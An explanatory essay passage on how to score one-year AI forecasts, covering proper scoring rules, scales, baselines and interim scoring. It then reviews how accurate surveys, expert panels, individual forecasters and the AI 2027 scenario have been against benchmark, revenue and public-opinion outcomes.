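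The CRPS also works well for someone who is unsure which of two trends will hold. If a forecaster gives equal probability to the time horizon ending the year at 17 hours or at 86, the CRPS, measured in doublings, is 0.58 for any outcome from 17 to 86 hours. A single forecast of 38 hours has no loss if it is exactly right, but a loss of about 1.17 if either trend holds. A forecaster who believes in the two trends therefore halves the expected loss by giving each equal probability instead of forecasting 38 hours.

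A log score for quantities depends only on the height of the forecast's probability curve at the outcome, so it ignores whether the rest of the probability was close to the outcome or far away. Metaculus considered scores that give credit for near misses but built its system on the log score, adding a small uniform amount to every curve so that no forecaster's loss becomes extreme. For AI quantities, near misses usually deserve credit, because measurement error alone can move a result by several points.

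### Why coverage is not enough

A common way to check 80% intervals is to count how many contain the outcome, which should be about 80%. A forecaster can look well calibrated on this check by giving absurdly wide intervals on four questions out of five and absurdly narrow ones on the fifth.

Judging interval forecasts only by their coverage and average width can favor the worse method. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods, and each method's 95% intervals contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals, 3.79 units wide on average, shrank them to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. Another method widened its intervals when uncertainty was higher. Its intervals averaged 4.00 units, but it had the better interval score, 9.55 against 10.64 (lower is better).

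The interval score is a proper scoring rule. For an 80% interval, it is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The 2025 survey collected such intervals, and coverage was particularly poor on its revenue question. The interval score would also measure how far the outcomes fell outside the intervals.

### The same miss on three scales

The 2025 survey's group forecasts were medians without percentiles, so only their distance from the outcome can count. For benchmarks, that distance depends heavily on the scale:

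| | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the survey began | 55.0% | 24.5% |
| Median forecast for the end of 2025 | 88% | 60% |
| Actual score | 80.9% | 72.6% |
| Error in percentage points | 7.1 too high | 12.6 too low |
| Error in log-odds | 0.55 too high | 0.57 too low |
| Error in time | about 5 months too early | about 3 months too late |

The OSWorld forecast was much worse in percentage points, but the two errors are nearly equal in log-odds, because a point near 90% represents more progress than a point near 60%. Measured in months, the OSWorld error is smaller, because its score rose faster and covered the same log-odds distance in less time.

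Log-odds are the best default for percentages, but they assume that a perfect model would score 100%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87% of the problems. If the real ceiling were 90%, correcting for it by dividing each score by 0.9 before taking log-odds would increase the survey's error from 0.55 to 1.6. If the ceiling were 87%, the median forecast would have been impossible to reach.

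The result used for scoring can matter as much as the scale. With Epoch AI's original figure of 66.3%, the OSWorld forecast would have been the smaller miss in both percentage points and log-odds. Its error measured in time is only a rough estimate, because the benchmark's tasks changed during the year.

Someone should set the scoring scale before the answers come in, because the scale can change who wins. In 2025, Eli Lifland both chose the scoring method and judged the answers, according to AI Futures Project.

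### Errors measured in time

A forecast's error in time is the gap between the date it gave for reaching a level and the date that level was reached. If revenue in the 2025 survey grew at a steady percentage rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, it passed the median forecast of $16 billion in early August, so the forecast was about five months late.

If a quantity doubles every d months, the approximate error in months is

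d × log₂(actual / forecast)

If a forecast is half the actual value, it is four months behind when the quantity doubles every four months, and seven months behind when it doubles every seven months, as it used to. As progress speeds up, forecasters can therefore make larger errors in the quantity but smaller errors in time.

Measuring a forecast's error in time can also reveal mistakes that look modest in percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, more than four years earlier than the median expert had forecast. This result was not yet final, because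 the benchmark changes its problems and models may do worse on later sets.

The timing error is harder to measure when a forecast was too optimistic. The 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have come true about five months late if log-odds had kept rising at the year's average rate. But if a benchmark stops being useful before any model reaches the forecast score, nobody can measure the full delay. A scorer can then only record a delay of at least some number of months. An average of completed cases would leave out such entries and make optimistic forecasters look better than they were. Graders of the scenario *AI 2027* have used a related measure, the pace multiplier, which compares the speed of real progress with the speed a forecast implied.

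### Skill and the choice of baseline

A loss means little until one knows how hard the questions were. A skill score compares the forecaster's average loss with that of a baseline forecast:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's loss / baseline's loss)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the baseline has a skill of 0, and any forecast worse than the baseline has a negative skill. On the three OpenAI questions, the median forecasts had a skill of 1 − 0.2575/0.25 = −0.03 against a baseline of always forecasting 50%.

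In an early example from Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts had a mean score of 0.19 on his original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill was 0.55. But a baseline should use only what people knew when they made their forecasts, and nobody knew in advance that it would rain three times. A baseline of 20%, which a forecaster might have taken from past weather records, would have scored 0.44.

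AI forecasts need at least two baselines, because beating "no change" is easy when everything is growing. In the earlier example, where revenue is imagined to reach $200 billion, the forecast of $110 billion has an error of 0.60 in logarithms. A forecast of no change from $30.4 billion would have an error of 1.88, so the $110 billion forecast has a skill of 0.68. But revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, and repeating that growth would lead to roughly $145 billion. Against that baseline, the forecast's skill is below −0.8, so although it correctly predicted growth, it would have done worse than extending the latest trend.

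Skill scores can also reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery note that these scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, although the problem fades as independent forecasts accumulate. Suppose a baseline gives an event 10% and a forecaster believes 30%. If an organiser calculates skill separately for each question and averages the results, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. The baseline's loss is tiny when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by it greatly magnifies even a small error. Averaging the losses before dividing avoids most of the problem, and subtracting the baseline's loss instead of dividing by it avoids all of it.

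For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's Baseline score subtracts the log score of a 50% forecast from the forecaster's log score. The formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and a 50% forecast scores zero. On the three OpenAI questions, the survey's medians would have scored 26, −74 and 38, an average of −3.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

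Metaculus also calculates a Peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. This directly adjusts for the question's difficulty, because a surprising event lowers everyone's log score. The Peer scores on each question add up to zero.

Suppose three people give 60%, 30% and 10% to an event that happens. Their Peer scores are about +124, +20 and −145. The second person gets a positive score despite giving the event less than a 50% chance. In AI forecasting, where whole groups have underestimated progress together, a good Peer score may only mean that someone was less wrong than the rest of the group. Peer scores also aren't comparable across groups. Epoch AI thinks the respondents to the 2025 survey were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else, so a cautious forecaster there faced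 very different competition from one on a general forecasting site.

When forecasters answer different questions, organisers must adjust the scores for difficulty, which adds an assumption that isn't needed when everyone answers the same questions. Epoch AI displays ForecastBench's adjusted results on a scale where an uninformed guess scores 50% and a perfect forecast scores 100%.

Ranking forecasters can also undo the benefits of a proper score. Someone trying to finish first among hundreds may do best to predict an extreme year, since an honest forecast near the middle rarely wins. Metaculus says its tournament prizes, which grow with the square of a forecaster's total score, are essentially proper if there are enough independent questions. That condition is harder to meet with AI questions, because their answers are correlated.

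### Scoring before the year is over

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by 31 December. These questions can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but they can't resolve no until the end of the year. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions in August will therefore include only those that resolved yes.

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 events, and 30 of them happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of August, 20 questions have resolved, all as yes, and the forecaster's mean Brier score is 0.49. Someone who gave every event 90% scores 0.01. At the end of December, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.57.

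Forecasts of records that can only rise have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A single measurement can show that this forecast was too low, but only the end of the year can show that it was too high. An interim review will therefore find underestimates before overestimates. In early December 2026, for example, Cotra's median ECI forecast is already known to be too low, while more aggressive forecasts are still unresolved.

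Reviewers sometimes grade forecasts before the outcome is known. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 midterm and governors' elections. It later marked the prediction as partly correct, but "still open" would have been a better grade because, as the report noted, the effect on the November results was still unresolved.

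Scoring needs one more safeguard when people update their forecasts during the year. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of happening at the end of March and no chance afterwards. If a site averages a forecaster's daily scores only while the question is open, it averages over three months if the milestone happens and twelve if it doesn't. The early forecast then counts four times as much when the milestone happens, so in January a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 63% instead of 30%. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period and scoring each day after an early resolution as zero.

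### A protocol for a set of forecasts

1. Before anyone answers, publish the scoring rules, scales, baselines and question weights. Record each forecast with its date.
2. For yes-or-no questions, use the Brier score and report the log loss beside it. Allow nothing closer to certainty than 0.1% or 99.9%, so that no loss is infinite.
3. For quantities, ask for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and average their quantile losses. Use logarithms for revenue and time horizons, log-odds for benchmark percentages, and plain points for the ECI.
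4. Divide each quantity's loss by the growth that its trend baseline predicted for the year. Since this number is fixed in advance, the score stays proper, and different quantities can share an average measured roughly in years of progress.
5. Score "no change" and "the trend continues" on the same questions. For yes-or-no questions, use 50% and, where one exists, a base rate from earlier years.
6. Average related questions within a topic before averaging across topics, so that three questions about one company's risk ratings don't count as three separate successes or failures.
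7. Wait until every deadline and measurement window has passed before publishing a ranking. Until then, list early answers without averaging them.
8. Publish each forecaster's loss minus the baseline's, along with the number of questions, the coverage of the intervals and the errors in months. Leave the individual answers visible so that readers can see whether one question decided the result.

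## How accurate have surveys and expert panels been?

Groups that forecast AI benchmark scores have usually guessed too low. Their forecasts were far too low on mathematics in 2022 and fairly close in 2025, but they are already far too low on several questions about 2026. The groups have guessed both too high and too low on revenue, public opinion and other effects of AI. Only a few exercises have compared such forecasts with results, and each had different participants, deadlines and incentives, so part of the pattern may reflect who answered.

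### An early one-year test

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants forecast the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The third tests whether models can recognise what happens in videos, and the fourth tests whether they can classify images altered to fool them.

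| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.4 too low |
| Videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 0.1 too low |
| Altered images (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.2 too high |

The results on MATH and MMLU were outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The other two forecasts were much closer, and the crowd overestimated progress only on altered images.

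Researchers announced Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3% on MATH, on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The crowd still badly underestimated how quickly models could improve. It expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva reached this level about three years earlier than forecast.

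Weak incentives and the site's limit on how wide a distribution people could enter could explain some of the error. The prize money came to about $20 per person for each forecast. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and they could use any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one in four chance that models would do better in 2026 than Minerva did in 2022.

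Nearly everyone made the same mistake, so it hardly affected the rankings. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one contestant reports finishing 70th out of 146, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions.

Some groups' forecasts were more accurate in the second year. In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that Metaculus forecasters had done slightly better than he had.

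Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and the previous year's results to learn from, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. In July 2022 their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts from the year before.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

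The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It rewarded 169 superforecasters and subject experts for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The tournament had 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved AI questions had deadlines two or three years away, so they don't test one-year forecasting directly.

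The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
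| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had thought this nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but both groups did worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have earned a Brier score of 0.25. The experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95.

Superforecasters may have done worse partly because they were slower to learn of new results. According to Steinhardt, in the first stage of the tournament they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, even though Minerva reached 50% at around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage. When the best score on a benchmark can rise by 43 points in a day, knowing the latest result can matter more than general forecasting skill.

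Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where progress was slower than either group forecast. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts' advantage on AI is therefore weak evidence that experts are better at forecasting technology in general.

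Individual participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. But "no change" can be a poor forecast for AI benchmarks. For MATH, it would have done worse than almost anyone in the tournament.

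The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but they were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Combining forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but on AI the participants mostly erred in the same direction.

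### The 2025 survey of AI enthusiasts

The AI Digest survey for 2025 is the best test of one-year AI forecasts so far, because it asked about several benchmarks and real-world quantities with the same deadline. Its 421 respondents were an unusual group, found mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

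| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
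| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The average share in the last column is 77%, close to the expected 80%. That is better than in the 2022 contest, but only a little over a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may be more careful than the rest. Everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so this is a small test of calibration despite the large number of respondents.

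RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. The median forecast was almost exactly right. But the final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the average estimated limit for the seven tasks, probably because they extended a trend without checking it against the limit.

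The FrontierMath median was even closer, partly by luck. People who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model had a median about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. The survey happened to get a mix of early and late answers that put the combined median at 40%.

A smaller crowd did much worse on the same question. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows an early median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, who gave only a 25% chance of a score below 52%. The median later fell to 42.4%, but forecasters could update during the year, so the later figure isn't a one-year forecast.

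The argument for high FrontierMath forecasts was plausible, but it assumed that models master one level of difficulty before moving on to the next, which they don't. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do both would score around 75%. In practice, models can guess some hard answers through informal reasoning while still failing easier problems.

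### Why respondents were wrong

The survey's largest benchmark error was 20 percentage points, on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' written explanations and found two likely reasons for the error. Some respondents called the tasks hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, since evidence that a model is good at hacking might draw scrutiny.

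The outdated starting value that respondents saw for Cybench may explain much of the rest. The median forecast implied a gain of 1.1 log-odds from 35%. The same gain from 45%, which OpenAI's o1 had already achieved, would have produced a forecast of 71% and removed nearly half of the error.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected fast progress because reasoning models do well at coding, companies work specifically to raise their scores on this benchmark, and benchmarks often saturate quickly once scores start rising. Epoch AI still finds these arguments sound and thinks a seven-point miss shouldn't change forecasters' views much. OpenAI later found faulty tests in the benchmark that could have held scores down, which supports Epoch AI's view.

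Respondents disagreed more about OSWorld. Those with high forecasts saw its computer tasks as engineering problems that developers could solve with enough effort. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on understanding what is on a screen, which language models did poorly. It turned out that models can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface.

As on OSWorld, respondents considered the hardest way to reach OpenAI's "high" rating for chemical and biological risk and overlooked an easier one. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating would rise to "high", and many argued that models would struggle to devise novel threats. But a model could also qualify by giving meaningfully better help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met this condition.

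Many respondents assumed revenue would grow by a factor of two to three a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Only 58% of their intervals contained the result, the lowest share in the table. Even people who were unusually optimistic about AI's capabilities didn't expect customers to spend that much on it so soon.

The same people greatly overestimated public concern. Some expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make technology a major political issue within the year. The median forecast of 2% was more than three times the result, a larger error, as a ratio, than the one on revenue. This is the only question in the table on which a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Epoch AI suspects that many people simply picked a round number that seemed small, but 2% is four times 0.5%.

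### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a broader membership. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecasters either ranked in the most accurate 2% in a US government forecasting tournament or were certified by the company Good Judgment.

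Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 already have results to compare them with:

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Under 32% for most panellists | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
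| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

The first and last rows rely on Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd is a member of the panel. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32%, which he calls more bullish than most, but models had already reached 40% at the end of 2025, a year before the deadline. Only 23% of the panel's experts had expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

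The 40% matches the figure that resolved the AI Digest question, so it most likely covers FrontierMath's main problem set and not Tier 4, its hardest tier. The 94% is harder to compare with the forecasts, because the June 2026 corrections described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* may explain some of the rise since December. The forecasts were too low even before those corrections.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a much smaller test. A reader pointed out in a comment on FRI's announcement that the hard set had only 15 problems when the panel answered, and that the best models had each solved one. GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. A model that typically solved 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in 20. The forecast was for the highest score of any model, so the chance that at least one would get lucky was higher. Todd puts the best score at the end of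 2025 at 53%, which would be eight of 15 problems, but the two figures may come from different problem sets. FRI says the final answer will be at least 33%, so the median expert forecast was too low by at least 19 percentage points, or 1.1 in log-odds.

The time-horizon forecast had a much shorter deadline. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon listed in the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months. That matches the long-run rate but is slower than the rate of recent years. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

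On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3 hours from the public and 3.5 hours from superforecasters, so this single release brought the record to about the level that all three groups expected for December. The median expert's forecast was only about 10% above the new record, with more than seven months left.

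Unlike a benchmark record, revenue could still fall before the end of the year, but it would have to drop by a tenth from its July level for the superforecasters' figure to be right. Panellists also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. According to Todd, most of them expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, about the same as the 4.1% of US work hours that AI assisted in November 2024. The actual figure was 5.7%.

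### Questions that should have taken decades

The biggest errors concern research-level mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. If the solution holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

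The expert panel was less pessimistic. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about the same prize problems in August and September 2025. The experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, which is an easier condition than solving one outright. Their forecast was much less wrong than the researchers' median because a 60% chance over 15 years is compatible with an early success, although it is also compatible with a long wait.

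Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would beat them on FRI's benchmark was 2028. That forecast hasn't resolved yet, although FRI thinks AI and the superforecasters are probably already level. On 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Cup uses different questions from FRI's benchmark, so the win doesn't resolve the forecast, but it makes 2028 look late.

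### The 2026 survey's questions

The questions in the 2026 AI Digest survey run until 31 December. Prices on Manifold's matching markets show what a similar group of people expected, but they changed during the year, so they are not the survey's medians and cannot be scored as one-year forecasts.

In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more at only 4%, and the implied median was about 68%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the corrected problems. The market's rules allow an updated version of comparable difficulty, so Astra's score should count unless the judge decides that the correction made the test substantially easier. Some of the traders' caution could be justified, because they could not be sure that developers would get a corrected test, and faulty answers might have kept any model below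 90%. But Astra also solved nearly every corrected problem sooner than they expected.

A market on the wider benchmark did better. In April, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at a 45% probability, and by September the best score was 94%. Traders had seen the previous winter's results, which the expert panel had not seen when it made its forecasts in 2025. They were also forecasting the end of the year from April, which is easier than forecasting it from the summer before.

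The answer to the survey's time-horizon question is less certain and now depends on how METR's November update counts towards the final calculation. Prices on Manifold have implied a median doubling time of about 3.9 months for 2026, with an 18% chance of less than three months and a 5% chance of more than seven. These traders expected the recent pace to continue, while the median expert on FRI's panel expected something close to the long-run rate.

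### Have one-year forecasts improved?

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the 2025 survey's medians were off by an average of 0.54 log-odds. The four forecasts in the 2022 contest were off by an average of 0.67. In both years, three of the four forecasts were too low. The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much, especially since it depends on when Minerva's result came out. If it had come out one day later, the 2022 average would have been 0.35, lower than the 2025 survey's.

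It is too early to calculate an average for 2026, because the forecasts that can already be checked are mostly the ones that were too low. But the FrontierMath miss will be the worst in this comparison however the others turn out. The gap between 32% and 94% is 3.5 in log-odds. The deadline was about four months further away than in 2025, but four months of ordinary progress would explain only a small part of that gap.

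Forecasts seem to depend more on who makes them than on the year. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents forecast a median FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of that year. Later in 2025, with more evidence available, most members of the expert panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI specialists, while the AI Digest respondents mostly followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. Such respondents look accurate in years of rapid progress, but the panel could be more accurate in a slow year.

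Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Before Steinhardt published his 2022 results, an analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. A later check of milestones from an expert survey found that ten had been achieved, close to the nine expected by that date.

The 2025 survey supports the common view that people forecast benchmarks better than AI's effects on the world. Epoch AI suggests that the real-world forecasts were worse partly because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from. But forecasters had clear past data on revenue and still underestimated it by nearly half. They also had data on public concern, which they overestimated. More data would not have shown them that revenue would grow faster than they thought plausible, or that most Americans would keep caring more about other problems.

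AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work both grew faster than forecasters expected, while public concern grew more slowly. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, and the effects on the whole economy have indeed been small so far. A forecaster who had responded to the benchmark misses by raising every estimate about AI would have done better on revenue but worse on public concern and the economy.

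## How have individual forecasters and company leaders done?

Forecasters who expected rapid AI progress often predicted too much for 2025 and then too little for 2026. Company leaders have usually named dates that were too early. Most of one prominent sceptic's predictions have been right, largely because he predicted that little would change. Another sceptic has been very confident and wrong. Most of these people graded themselves and few gave probabilities, so their records are harder to compare than those of surveys.

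### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are among the easiest to check, because she gives percentiles or probabilities and a fixed deadline. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion.

In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that she had made her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting value by a growth factor. Her best guess is that the starting value was too low. A friend who looked into it estimated that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If that is right, the same nearly fourfold growth would have given about $24 billion, which removes about 60% of the error, measured as a ratio. She had also misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue,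 which did come to about $17 billion, but she concluded that the misreading hadn't affected her answer.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20, but she went higher because the recent trend might be faster. On 5 March, less than two months later, she guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours, well above her earlier 80th percentile of about 40. Her January median implied a doubling about every five months, while growing from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling about every three months or slightly longer.

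She based the change partly on METR's very uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. She also pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Nobody has confirmed either number, because both are beyond what METR's earlier tasks could reliably measure. By March she had joined METR, so her employer produces the measurements that will determine whether her forecast was right.

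In January, Cotra also described five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed all ten:

| Subject | Task at 80% | Status on 13 August | Task at 20% | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | Not done |
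| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a game with ten hours of play that rivals a classic | Not done |
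| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish | Disputed |

If her probabilities were well calibrated, we would expect AI to manage four tasks on the first list and one on the second. By August, with more than four months left, it had managed three on the first and one on the second, counting the probable and disputed cases, which fits her probabilities well. She said that AI is reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but this is harder to check because she gave no dates within the year.

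Cotra graded the tasks with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable judged that an AI had probably organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Fable also counted the four-minute film as done at first, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

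The mathematics paper was the hardest to grade. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could verify, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she considers the forecast "beaten in spirit". Counting it as a yes instead of a no would raise her average Brier score by 0.06. For comparison, a calibrated forecaster would expect an average of 0.16. She notes that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

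We will probably learn little about her accuracy from her most extreme forecasts for 2026. She gave a 10% chance that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter, and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. If neither happens, she will score almost the same as a forecaster who gave half or twice those probabilities.

### How fast is progress compared with *AI 2027*?

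The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives dates and figures without probabilities. To grade it, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, use a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is on the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The simplest way to calculate one is

pace = months the scenario took to reach a level / months reality took to reach it

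For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, company valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months, so its valuation rose about a third as fast as in the scenario.

In February 2026, the authors estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was especially slow. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion compared with the scenario's $18 billion. The authors judged that most of the events they had described were on schedule, including companies heavily advertising AI assistants that few people use.

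The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, and this raises the second set of figures. The authors preferred to average by category so that one topic wouldn't dominate. They had an interest in looking accurate, but this choice gave them the lower grade.

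The curve published in the original scenario contained a mistake, so its forecast of METR's 80% time horizon can also be graded in two ways. The horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which is the right comparison for grading what readers saw in 2025. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the model behind the scenario, which is the better comparison for judging that model.

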